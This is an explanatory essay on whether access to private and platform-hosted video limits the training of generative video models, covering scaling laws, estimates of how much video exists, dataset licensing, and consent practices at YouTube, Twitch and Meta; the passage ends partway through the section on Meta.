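# Access to private video and personal data as a limit on training generative models, and the question of consent

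## What it means for a video model to be short of data

A video generator is a program that produces moving pictures, now often with sound, from a written description or a still image. Examples include Google's Veo, Alibaba's Wan and Kandinsky Lab's Kandinsky models. Such a program learns how water pours or how a person turns their head from recorded footage, usually millions of short clips, rather than from hand-written rules. Some researchers and companies now think the supply of footage has become the main obstacle to better models. They say the most useful footage is on phones, in company archives or on platforms such as YouTube that restrict access to it, and that much of it shows people who have not been asked for their consent. Whether they are right depends partly on law and ownership, and also on what footage contributes to training.

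### How a video generator learns

Raw video needs a good deal of preparation before a model can train on it, and much of it is discarded. *Summer-22B* (Ryu and Han, 2026) describes building a video model from scratch at the company fal. The team started with recordings of ten to twenty minutes, cut them wherever the shot changed, and kept pieces of 3 to 30 seconds. Software then removed slideshows, duplicates, and ugly or motionless clips, and other software wrote captions for the remaining 50 million or so. In *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's report on its model, the first round of filters removed about half of what the team had gathered.

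Next, a separate network called an autoencoder compresses each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, from which it can rebuild the pictures fairly faithfully. Wan's autoencoder shrinks a video fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, used the same autoencoder on footage from car cameras, reducing each 25-frame clip from roughly 10 million numbers to about 233,000. The generator works only on the compressed version, which saves a lot of arithmetic.

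Then the training program spoils the clip on purpose. It takes the compressed clip, x₁, and a grid of random numbers of the same size, x₀, and blends them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The program draws a new value of t between 0 and 1 each time. The blend is almost pure noise when t is near 0 and almost the clean clip when t is near 1. The network receives the blend, the value of t and some guidance, such as the caption or the first frame, and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8, the matching noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The blend is then −0.1 and the correct prediction is 1.2. If the network predicts 1.0, the squared error is 0.04. The program averages these errors over the whole grid, adjusts the network slightly to reduce them, and moves on to the next batch of clips.

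To make a new video, the trained network starts from pure noise and uses its own predictions to turn it, in small steps, into an encoded clip, which the autoencoder converts back into pictures. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes the same broad method, so both open and closed systems use it.

The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Wan comes in versions with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the models in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) have 3 billion and 29 billion. Computation is the total arithmetic done in training. It grows with the number of parameters and the number of clips the network processes, so a developer on a fixed budget can increase one only by reducing the other.

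Developers usually measure a video model's progress by its validation loss, which is its prediction error on footage held back from training. A lower loss is better. Besnier and colleagues held back 5 per cent of their videos and divided the material by whole trips, so that no drive appeared in both the training and validation sets. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) treats validation loss as an effective proxy for performance, though it is a slightly imprecise one. The largest driving model had the lowest loss but scored worse than a model about an eighth of its size on one of four measures of picture quality.

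### Unique footage and training exposure

"More data" can mean more unique footage or more training exposure, and people discussing data shortage often switch between the two meanings. Unique footage is the amount of different video in the training set, counted once no matter how often the network trains on it. Training exposure is the total number of samples the network processes during training, including repeats. One full pass through the set is called an epoch.

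The driving study reports both the number of distinct clips in its dataset and the number of samples used in training. Its 5,500 hours of recordings yielded about 6.3 million distinct clips of 2.5 seconds each, and the models were trained on between 10 and 28 million samples, or 1.6 to 4.5 epochs. The smaller Kandinsky model's main stage of joint training on picture and sound used 14.7 million samples (57,500 steps of 256) from a set of 7 million segments, or about two epochs. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast about text, likewise warns that a language model's dataset can contain far fewer tokens (the small units into which a model divides its data) than the model processes in training.

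A developer can raise exposure by training for longer, but can add unique footage only by obtaining more video. Complaints about access are therefore about unique footage, and evidence that longer training helps does not support them. Experiments have to determine how far repeated clips can replace new ones. In one fairly small driving model, Besnier and colleagues cut the pool of footage a hundredfold while keeping exposure equal, and the loss rose only slightly.

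### The scaling formula

Researchers summarise how a model improves with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the results of many training runs. The common form is

L(x) = L₀ + A·x^(−α)

L is the validation loss and x is whatever the developer increases: parameters, training exposure, computation or unique footage. L₀ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became. A is the gap above that floor when x equals 1, and α determines how fast the gap shrinks as x grows.

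To illustrate the curve's shape with invented values, let x be the amount of unique footage in thousands of hours, with L₀ = 0.10, A = 0.40 and α = 0.5.

| Unique footage (hours) | Gap above the floor | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 64,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Every fourfold increase in footage halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.10. The first 3,000 extra hours lower the loss by 0.20, while the last 48,000 lower it by only 0.05, so an hour in the last batch reduces the loss about one sixty-fourth as much as an hour in the first. With a smaller α, halving the gap takes more footage; at α = 0.2, it takes a 32-fold increase. No amount of footage brings this model's loss below 0.10. To lower that floor, the developer has to change something else, such as the size of the network.

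What a scaling curve can predict depends on what its x-axis measures. A scaling law fitted to training exposure can be used to estimate how much a longer run would help, but not how much a newly opened archive would add.

### Where the idea of a data shortage comes from

The belief that data must keep pace with model size comes from a result about language models. Until 2022, developers of these models mostly spent extra computation on more parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of model size. Earlier work had recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

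Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and came to a different answer. Model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the computation calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. One of their methods fits a formula with two shortfalls in it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Enlarging the model shrinks the second term but not the third, so a developer who only adds parameters eventually gains very little. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computation on 300 billion tokens.

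Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the study, reports that others have also found that parameters and training tokens should grow roughly together, but that the best ratio depends on the quality of the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers deliberately use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run.

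Hoffmann and colleagues report in a footnote that they trained on fewer tokens than their corpus contained, which is the most important detail for the question of access. Unique data and training exposure were therefore practically the same quantity, and the experiment could not show which of them had to grow. This hardly mattered for text in 2022, but it matters a great deal for a developer with a fixed stock of video, who can keep raising D by repeating the same footage. Ryu and Han point out that models trained by removing noise scale differently from language models that predict the next token, so the ratio of 20 cannot be assumed to hold for video. The weaker point that a bigger model tends to need more data of some kind still applies.

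### Four kinds of access

Video falls into four classes by who can access it. The first is footage that is free to reuse because its makers openly licensed it or its copyright has expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes transcripts of more than 1.1 million such YouTube videos, totalling over 470,000 hours. Its compilers picked some 2,000 channels by hand because uploaders often put an open licence on other people's work. Research datasets can also have unclear licences, so being able to download one is little evidence of a right to use it. The licence table in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) lists YouTube-8M, a well-known collection, as "Unspecified".

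The second class is platform-hosted video, which anyone can watch but whose files are controlled by a company such as YouTube or TikTok. The third is private footage, which its holders never published and which ranges from phone camera rolls to company archives. The fourth is video that nobody has recorded yet, which a developer can get only by sending out cameras. Footage can move between classes. For example, the driving recordings did not exist before June 2025. The company NATIX gathered them by December of that year, supplied them to the researchers, and has since begun to publish them in stages.

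The European Commission classifies training data by how the developer obtained it. Its *General FAQ* on the training-data summaries that EU law requires from developers of general-purpose models lists public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. The same holiday clip may therefore be user data for the platform that hosts it and scraped data for a rival.

Outsiders often cannot establish which classes of data the leading generators draw on. Alibaba's team mentions "internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data", and Ryu and Han keep their sources secret. Google describes how it filtered Veo 3's training videos but not where they came from, and Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for the later Veo 3.1 Lite refers readers back to Veo 3.

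Platform-hosted video causes the most confusion because it looks freely available. The platform's terms let a viewer watch a stream. Training involves copying the file, storing it and running it through a network many times, which permission to watch does not cover. Someone may also hold the copyright, and the people in the video have rights under privacy law, whether or not they know the uploader.

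Sixteen privacy authorities addressed this last point in their *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), posted on the website of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. They wrote that personal information anyone can see still falls under privacy law in most jurisdictions. A contract that allows scraping, meaning automated bulk copying from websites, cannot by itself make the scraping lawful, and platforms that train on their own users' data must obey the same laws. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has since reached a similar position. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a draft for public consultation, note that scraping often happens without the knowledge of the people concerned. According to the law firm Sidley's *What Do the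 European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the draft means that putting data online does not amount to consent to its scraping. A developer may still find another legal ground for scraping, but has to make the case for it.

### When access is the binding limit

Access to data is the binding limit on a video model only if, with methods and computation held fixed, newly opened data would improve the model more than the same effort spent on methods or computation. Showing that more footage would help somewhat is not enough, because the formula above implies this for any finite x. By that standard, every model would always be short of data, and of computation and good methods too.

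In the same invented model, a developer with 1,000 hours of video who obtains 3,000 more reduces the loss from 0.50 to 0.30, and few other investments are likely to match that. A developer with 16,000 hours needs another 48,000 to reduce it from 0.20 to 0.15. If the same money would buy enough computation to reach 0.13, lack of access to private video isn't limiting the second developer, however much of it exists.

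If computation is held fixed, the network still sees the same number of samples, so new clips replace repeats rather than adding to the total. "Effort" also needs a common unit, in practice money or working time, and it must cover work on the footage as well as the purchase price. Ryu and Han spent about $300,000 on their project, half of it on computation, and report that work on the dataset took up most of their effort. A newly opened archive would require more of that work. The result also depends on the footage used for validation, since a test on held-back street scenes will show little of what a model has learned from kitchens.

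Whether video data exists, whether a developer can reach it, whether the developer may use it, and whether it would help are therefore four separate questions. The videos in a locked camera roll exist, but a developer can't reach them. An ordinary YouTube clip is technically within reach, but it is unclear whether the developer may use it. An openly licensed lecture can be both reached and used, but it may add little, because people talking to a camera are already over-represented in video datasets and *Wan* deliberately reduces their share. Alibaba's filters also exclude amateur recordings with pronounced camera shake, which would keep some private phone videos out of training even if every owner agreed.

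## The claim that access is the limit, and how much video exists

People who complain of a data shortage may mean that developers have already used nearly everything worth training on, or that they have used very little of what exists because most of the world's data belongs to people and companies who keep it to themselves. Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm argue for the second view in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*. Both work at OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to use private data without handing it over. They want the US government to fund a programme built on such methods, so they have a stake in the answer, though their figures are easy enough to check.

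### The access argument

Trask and Strahm say that every major advance in AI came with a large increase in data. Their examples include ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, and the web text used to train OpenAI's GPT models. They say better chips and algorithms matter too, but can't be used to their full potential without more data.

Trask and Strahm then compare the data developers use with the data that exists. Of the ten language models they list, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has the largest training set, with 30 trillion tokens, or about 180 terabytes of text. (A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and some phones now hold one.) The research group Epoch AI has dataset sizes, reported or estimated, for 952 models, and none is larger. Companies that publish nothing might be using 10 to 100 times more data, but they would need 10 to 100 times the computation, and Trask and Strahm see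 no sign of that in the number of chips the leading companies use. The world has digitised some 180 to 200 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), most of it private.

They conclude from this that data is plentiful and access to it is the problem. They mention stricter privacy laws, platforms that block crawlers, and copyright disputes, but mostly blame the market. Someone who sells data sells a copy, loses control of it, and turns the buyer into a possible competitor for the next sale, so most owners prefer not to sell. They propose "attribution-based control", under which owners would decide which of a model's predictions their data may support.

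Dividing 180 zettabytes by 180 terabytes gives one billion, which is larger than the number in the title. Even a training set of 300 terabytes would fit into the total 600 million times. Trask and Strahm write "over a million times" in their summary and "a billion times" later, where they compare the total with GPT-4's data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* puts the share that AI has used at under 0.01 per cent, which is correct but very cautious, since Behemoth's text is about a ten-millionth of one per cent of the total. These differences don't weaken the argument, because even if 99.9 per cent of the zettabytes were worthless, the remainder would still be a million times larger than the biggest training set on the list.

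The history gives less support to the claim that access is the limit. By Trask and Strahm's own account, the text for the GPT models came from the public internet, DeepMind's game-playing systems generated their data by playing, and OpenAI's InstructGPT was trained on data from customers and hired workers. Data mattered in all these cases, but none of them involved gaining access to a private archive, so we can't infer from them what such access would do.

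The need for chips would also limit how much of the data a developer could use. If a hundred times more data needs a hundred times more computation, then training a network of the same size once on a million times more data would need a million times more computation, which nobody has. The developer could train on only a tiny part of the archive, so the archive's value would depend on that part rather than on its total size. That part could still be very valuable if the archive held things that no public source contains.

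### What a zettabyte counts

A total in bytes is a poor measure of how much training material exists. Villalobos and colleagues, who work with Epoch AI, cite a 2018 estimate by the market research firm IDC that the world "created, captured, or replicated" 33 zettabytes of data in a year. Such an estimate counts a film again each time a server copies it, and it includes data that nobody keeps. IDC also gave no breakdown into text, pictures and video. Trask and Strahm treat their 180 zettabytes as a stock that has built up over time. If the figure comes from a yearly count like IDC's, the stock that a developer could open is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

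Machines also produce a lot of data. Villalobos and colleagues mention astronomy and genomics, which generate several million terabytes a year even after compression. Taken at face value, that is about a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. They leave it out of their forecast because so much of it is redundant or noisy, and nobody knows whether it would help a language model.

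Even on the public web, only a small share of the data is useful for training. An average page in their data carries about 7,000 bytes of text, while the whole page, including its code, is 10 to 20 times larger. They think developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of the deduplicated text without hurting the model. Together, these two reductions leave between one byte in 25 and one in 200. The usable share of security footage is probably no larger, since people wrote those web pages for others to read, while a camera that films an empty car park all night fills a disk as quickly as one that films a market.

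The private data that Trask and Strahm find most valuable includes health records, financial transactions, industrial sensor readings and supply-chain information. They argue that it is unusually accurate because organisations depend on it and keep checking it. This argument is reasonable for a medical or logistics model, but it doesn't apply to video. People don't check the videos on their phones for accuracy, and hospital billing records contain no visual information, such as how cloth folds, that a video model could learn from.

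Bytes are also a poor unit for comparing video with text. Suppose an hour of compressed high-definition video takes 2 gigabytes. The 180 terabytes of text in Behemoth would then equal only 90,000 hours of video. A million hours, a plausible amount for a training set, would take up more than ten times as much space. Measuring video in hours avoids this problem and allows comparison with the datasets that video developers describe.

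### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the opposing view in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. In the passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he says that computation keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI", said the field had "hit peak data", and concluded that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from data in bulk, would end. Elon Musk similarly said in January 2025 that the human data for training AI was exhausted.

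Trask and Strahm wrote partly in answer to these two statements, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Sutskever was talking about the internet, while they are talking about data outside its public part. A developer could train on every useful public page and still have used none of the world's hospital records. Both sides agree that this developer would find it hard to find the next large batch of data.

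One half of Sutskever's claim, that data is not growing, is plainly wrong for video. There may be only one internet, but it holds much more video than it did when he spoke. YouTube reports that its users upload more than 20 million videos a day, or over 7 billion a year.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has made this point about video in an interview with the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers, titled "What Happens After A 1,000,000x AI Compute Leap?". According to digifella's *Jeff Dean on AI’s Future* (2026), a summary of the interview written by one of Google's Gemini models, Dean disputes that the world is running out of training data and gives video as an example of data developers have yet to use. The same answer covers synthetic data, repeated passes over existing data, and algorithms that learn more from each example. None of those requires new footage, so Dean only partly supports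 the access argument. Google also owns YouTube, so video that Google has simply not used yet may be unavailable to its competitors.

### Epoch AI's estimates of 2024

Villalobos and colleagues tried to replace such statements with numbers. In the 2024 version of their forecast, they estimated that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They reduced this figure for quality, then increased it because a model can usefully read the same text several times. For example, if a fifth of the text is good enough and three passes are worthwhile, 510 trillion tokens become 306 trillion. Their own estimate of the "effective stock" was about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes repeated text as well as unique text.

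Based on trends at the time, Villalobos and colleagues expected language models to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Two years earlier, they had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They attribute the later date to two findings about how to make better use of existing text. Carefully filtered web text could do better than hand-picked collections, which made the stock of good text five times larger. Training on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which increased the supply by another factor of two to five.

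The paper also estimates that images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, without giving a range for either. Both are raw totals, so the fair comparison is with the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, not the effective stock of 300 trillion.

To convert images to tokens, the researchers started with an earlier finding that an image holds at least as much information as about three tokens of text. Programs that feed images to a model often use hundreds of tokens for each, though many of these are probably redundant. The researchers took the geometric mean of these two figures, about 30. For video, they assumed that each second holds as much information as a separate image. YouTube's users were uploading 500 hours a minute, or about a trillion seconds a year, and the researchers assumed ten years at that rate. Since YouTube had 7 per cent of internet traffic,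 they divided by 0.07 to include the rest of the web.

These steps don't lead to the published figure. At 30 tokens a second, the total is about 4,050 trillion. The 1,350 trillion in the paper corresponds to 10 tokens a second. The researchers themselves add, in a footnote, that nearly all the useful information in a video may be in the speech, which can't exceed four or five tokens a second. The total depends almost entirely on this choice:

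| Value of one second of video | Video on the web, in text tokens |
|---|---|
| 30 tokens, the stated assumption | about 4,050 trillion |
| 10 tokens, which matches the published total | about 1,350 trillion |
| 4 to 5 tokens, if only speech counts | about 540 to 680 trillion |

The assumption that every second is like a new image is generous, too, because in a recorded lecture the picture barely changes from one second to the next. Traffic is a doubtful guide to how much a site stores, because it mostly reflects how much people watch. Above all, the conversion is meant to estimate how useful video is to a language model. For a video generator, a second of silent waterfall footage may be more useful than a second of someone reading the news. The compressed clips in the driving study by Besnier and colleagues contain about 93,000 numbers per second. Many of those are surely redundant as well,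 but they give an idea of how far 30 tokens is from what such a model works with.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that images and video together were about as large as the stock of text, so adding them would not prevent a shortage of training data for language models for long. They also estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each held about a quadrillion tokens. Adding this private text to the web would raise the total to about three quadrillion and postpone the shortage by a year and a half. But they doubted that developers would get to use it at scale, given the violation of privacy, the likely legal trouble, the quality of the writing, and the number of rival companies that hold the data.

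This is a problem for the access argument. Training sets for language models had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, and at that pace a threefold increase in supply would last about fifteen months. A millionfold increase would last almost sixteen years, assuming somebody could pay for the computation. Much depends on whether the usable part of the world's private data is closer to three times the public stock or to a million times. Villalobos and colleagues got their small multiple by counting posts and messages on particular platforms, and Trask and Strahm got their large one by counting bytes. For text, counting posts and messages is much more convincing.

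### Measuring YouTube

Nobody has counted all the world's video. YouTube holds a very large part of it but publishes no total. Ethan Zuckerman's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found a way to estimate that total from outside the company, and Zuckerman explains the method in *How big is YouTube?*

Every YouTube video has an address that ends in eleven characters. The first ten can each take 64 values and the last only 16, which makes 2⁶⁴ possible addresses, or about 18.4 quintillion. The researchers generated addresses at random and looked to see whether a video was there. Zuckerman compares this to dialling random telephone numbers within one area code. If the code allows ten million numbers and one call in a hundred connects, about 100,000 of the numbers are in use. For YouTube the corresponding formula is

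number of videos ≈ 2⁶⁴ × (videos found ÷ addresses tried)

So many addresses are empty that trying them one at a time would take practically forever. The group could check about 32,000 at once, largely because YouTube's search ignores capitalization. About one in 50,000 of these searches found a video. These rounded numbers give about 11.5 billion videos, and the group's own calculation in late 2023 gave 13.325 billion.

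The researchers collected more than 10,000 videos for *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a sample large enough to keep the random error to about one per cent. The paper covers only publicly visible videos, so the total would be higher if it included those that people have uploaded to YouTube and kept private. The group also checked its result with a quicker method, described in *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026). YouTube's search indexes the part of an address before a hyphen separately, so a short random string can bring up a real video. This method produced a similar sample in hours instead of months. Such measurements have since become harder to repeat because YouTube now often slows down or blocks automated queries, which Zheng and colleagues partly attribute to companies scraping the site for AI training data.

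The most recent figure comes from the research firm Omdia, which counted 29 billion YouTube videos on 30 December 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026*, 2026). Their total running time was 280,000 years, or about 2.45 billion hours. A training set of a million hours would be 0.04 per cent of that.

Omdia sells the full report to subscribers and publicly describes its method only as an "innovative sampling methodology", so its figure deserves less trust than Zuckerman's. It fits reasonably well with other evidence. The Amherst group's estimate for the middle of 2024, which TechSpot reported, was 14.8 billion videos. To reach 29 billion eighteen months later, YouTube would have had to add about 26 million a day, somewhat more than the "over 20 million" that the company gives. The estimates of total hours agree more closely. Epoch AI assumes ten years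 of uploads at 500 hours a minute, which comes to 2.6 billion hours for YouTube alone. Since two rough calculations by different methods give similar totals, 2 to 3 billion hours is probably about right.

The number of hours is a better guide to how much video exists than the number of videos. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), which also covers Omdia's findings, reports that Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical clips, make up over 90 per cent of new uploads. Omdia's totals give an average of about five minutes a video, while the typical video in the Amherst sample lasted 64 seconds, so a minority of long recordings must account for most of the running time. Omdia also names AI-generated content as one cause of recent growth. If that is right, some of the new video was not recorded by a camera.

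Most of it also looks amateur. In the Amherst sample, according to TechSpot, 14 per cent of videos had a professional set or background, 38 per cent showed signs of editing, and more than half had shaky camerawork. Filters like Alibaba's would presumably remove many of the shaky ones. The plainness may be an advantage for some purposes, since polished productions tend to leave out ordinary rooms and streets. Omdia found that the least-watched 99 per cent of videos receive only 9 per cent of viewing time, but a clip can be useful for training even if few people watch it.

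If filtering removed 99 of every 100 hours, YouTube would still provide 24.5 million hours of video. The clips used to train *Summer-22B* totaled at most about 420,000 hours. The claim that far more video exists than most developers train on is therefore correct, and it doesn't depend on Trask and Strahm's total, which is in zettabytes. At 2 gigabytes an hour, all of YouTube would take up about one part in 37,000 of that total. YouTube stores several versions of each video, but even ten times as many bytes would be only about one part in 3,700.

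### Private footage

No comparable estimate of private footage supports the larger claim. Trask and Strahm don't separate video from other private data, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate only private text. The Amherst method can't measure private footage either, because phones and company servers have no common set of addresses to sample.

Villalobos and colleagues do offer a rough upper limit. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors, the chips behind camera lenses, in 2020. If every one of them had recorded without a break for a year, the result would have been about 60 trillion hours, more than a thousand times the group's estimate for the whole web. Most cameras are off most of the time. If each one recorded a minute a day and the owners kept everything, that would make 43 billion hours in a year, or 17 times all of YouTube. At a minute a month, it would be 1.4 billion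 hours, a little over half of YouTube. I know of no measurement that shows which rate is closer to the truth, and people also delete what they film. There is probably more private footage than public, but any figure for it is a guess.

### What the public datasets contain

The video that researchers share for training is much better documented. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, by a volunteer collective called the Data Provenance Initiative, covers 104 public video datasets from 2009 to 2024. Together they contain 1.13 million hours, or just under 0.05 per cent of YouTube's running time. Most of those hours come from YouTube, although the paper puts the amount at nearly a million hours in one passage and at 71 per cent of the total, which would be about 800,000 hours, in another.

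The volunteers traced each dataset to its sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers, and compared the dataset's licence with the terms at the source. The two often differ. Only a third of the hours come under a dataset licence that rules out commercial use, but 99 per cent carry some such restriction from at least one source. This happens when someone collects clips from a platform and releases them under a permissive licence, or under none, and others repackage the set without passing on the original terms. More than a third of the video datasets had no documented licence. A company that checked only the dataset's licence could easily think it had permission that the source never gave.

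The 99 per cent figure is based on the written terms, and the Initiative leaves open whether a court would enforce them. The audit also omits the collections that companies assemble for their own generators, which may be far larger. To be included, a video dataset had to be published, highly cited or downloaded at least 100 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Academic organisations account for 71 per cent of the releases.

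But the audit suggests that very little public video is available to a developer who follows the rules. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos whose makers chose a permissive licence. The same terms let Google use uploads in connection with YouTube's business, which may include training Google's own models.

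## How platforms use the video their users upload

Google confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains AI models on YouTube videos. CNBC's *Creators say they didn’t know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025) names Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and the video generator Veo 3. Google said that it uses only a subset of the videos and honours its agreements with particular creators and media companies, but even a small subset of YouTube would be a very large training set. Creators cannot opt out, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*. Google's view is that they already gave permission by accepting a licence when they uploaded their videos.

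### What an uploader agrees to

Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), uploaders keep ownership of their videos and grant YouTube a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license" to copy, distribute, adapt and show them. YouTube may do so in connection with the service or with its own business and that of its affiliates, meaning the other companies in the Alphabet group, "now or in the future". The terms don't mention AI training, so Google's permission to train on the videos presumably rests on the word "business". A court could interpret what uploaders agree to more narrowly.

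The licence wording is much older than generative AI. When users worried about it, YouTube (2006) explained in a blog post that it needed the licence so that other websites could embed its videos. The Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School published a commentary on an early version, which already covered the business of YouTube's affiliates, and thought the clause neither the best nor the worst it had seen. The sentence that uploaders accept has hardly changed since then, although Google now trains models on their videos.

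In 2006 YouTube promised that once someone removed a video, "we cannot do a thing with that content". Today its licence to use a video continues for a "commercially reasonable period" after deletion, and it may keep copies on its servers as long as it does not display, distribute or perform them. Training a model would not ordinarily count as displaying, distributing or performing a video, so it is unclear whether a deleted video can still end up in a training set. Deleting a video also does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

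YouTube can also change its terms. It promises reasonable notice of material changes, except in urgent cases and when it launches a new product or feature, and a new AI tool could easily count as one. It tells users who disagree with the changes to "remove any Content you uploaded and stop using the Service". People who make their living from a channel would lose income by doing so.

Uploaders also promise that they hold the necessary rights to their videos, and they agree to cover YouTube's costs if they violate someone else's rights, including privacy rights. If a bystander complains about a video, the contract makes the uploader responsible, even if the uploader didn't know the video would be used for training.

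### Permission for other companies

Creators have much more say over training by companies other than Google. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes a setting that is off by default. A creator can turn it on for specific companies on a list, or for all third-party companies, including ones not on the list. YouTube may then share a video with a company if every other rights holder has also allowed it. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* names the 17 companies on the list when the setting appeared, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the video-generation company Runway.

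Creators have little reason to turn on the YouTube setting that lets other companies train on their videos. YouTube doesn't arrange payment, and it warns that it can't control what those companies do with the videos. A creator who never opens the settings page may therefore contribute to Google's models but not to anyone else's. YouTube describes the setting as a way for creators to keep control of their work. It does give them control over use by Google's rivals, but it also protects Google's advantage over those rivals.

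### The Twitch dispute

Amazon's live-streaming service Twitch, by contrast, announced a new account setting called "Training for Generative AI" on 12 August 2026 and switched it on for everyone. The streaming reporter Zach Bussey had written on 31 July that Twitch and Amazon were planning to train generative AI on streams. Twitch's terms already gave it an "irrevocable, fully sub-licenseable" right to whatever people broadcast, as quoted in WpStream's *Twitch’s terms of service never mention AI. Read them anyway*.

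Twitch revised two legal documents the same day. *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), a guide by LiveReacting, which sells streaming tools, compares them with the earlier versions. Twitch added a passage to its Privacy Notice that allows it to use personal information to develop generative AI. The Terms of Service used to tie Twitch's licence to "monetizing the Twitch Services" and now tie it to "Twitch and/or its affiliates' business". LiveReacting reasonably warns against treating the licence change as an AI clause, since Twitch has not linked it to AI and the terms never mention AI. But the new wording is close to YouTube's, and Amazon is an affiliate, so streamers would now find it harder to argue that their licence covers only Twitch's own needs.

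Twitch's AI training setting covers a channel's streams, recordings, clips, chat, text and images. Turning it off keeps that material out of future training of Amazon models that generate text, audio, images or video. Captions, recommendations, sponsorship tools and AutoMod, which screens chat, keep working when the setting is off. Twitch argues that some of these functions protect everyone and that "turning those off for one person would weaken safety and security" for the rest, as quoted in Engadget's *Twitch streamers can now refuse to let Amazon train its genAI models*.

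Each channel's owner decides whether Amazon can train on the messages in its chat, even those from viewers who have themselves opted out. People who appear on camera have the same problem. Hawkins (2026), in *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI*, reports that Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, could not say what would happen to opted-out users who appear in other people's streams. Minton called it "a good question" and added that Twitch had no plans to show who had opted out, so a streamer who wanted to respect a guest's choice would have to ask.

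Streamers and viewers objected. Users had asked in May for training to be off by default, and Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams* describes thousands of comments supporting a post that called for giving creators a choice. "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in," Minton replied on a company livestream, according to TechSpot's *Twitch finally gives streamers AI training opt out* (2026). He added that almost every content service has training on by default. Mary Kish, Twitch's head of community, presented the opt-out as a response to users who did not want to train AI models. Hawkins reports that the company had not emailed users about it, partly because not everyone reads email.

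It is less clear whether Amazon trained on streams before August. TechSpot writes that it had done so for years. The evidence is Minton's answer at a 2024 event, where someone asked whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models and he said "Yeah, for sure". In 2026 he said he did not know what Amazon had used. Wilde (2026), in *Amazon’s Twitch is using livestreams to train its generative AI*, treats the August announcement as Amazon's first indication that it might use any broadcast for training. The 2024 answer makes some earlier training likely, but it doesn't show whether Amazon trained a video generator or how many streams it used. The timing matters because the opt-out covers only future training, and LiveReacting found no procedure for withdrawing material from earlier models.

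Twitch users can also submit requests to object to or restrict the use of their personal information, according to a version of *Your Privacy Controls & Choices* from before the new setting. Residents of some places, including the European Economic Area, Brazil and California, may have further rights. Closing an account deletes the profile, though Twitch may retain other information.

Minton's "nobody" is surely an exaggeration, and he offered no survey to support it, but he was in a good position to guess. If he is even roughly right, much of the footage that platforms can train on is available only because most people never change a default. YouTube's setting for outside companies is the kind of opt-in he expected to fail.

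### Photos and videos that nobody posted

For years Meta trained its models on images posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 it began testing a feature that gives it access to unposted pictures on people's phones. Some Facebook users who tried to post a Story saw a pop-up asking them to allow "cloud processing", which would let Facebook copy material from the phone's camera roll to Meta's servers and suggest collages and edits. According to Hyperallergic's *New Meta AI Feature Raises Photo Privacy Concerns*, tapping "Allow" also meant accepting Meta's AI terms, and the pop-up included the notice "Media and facial features can be analyzed by Meta AI."

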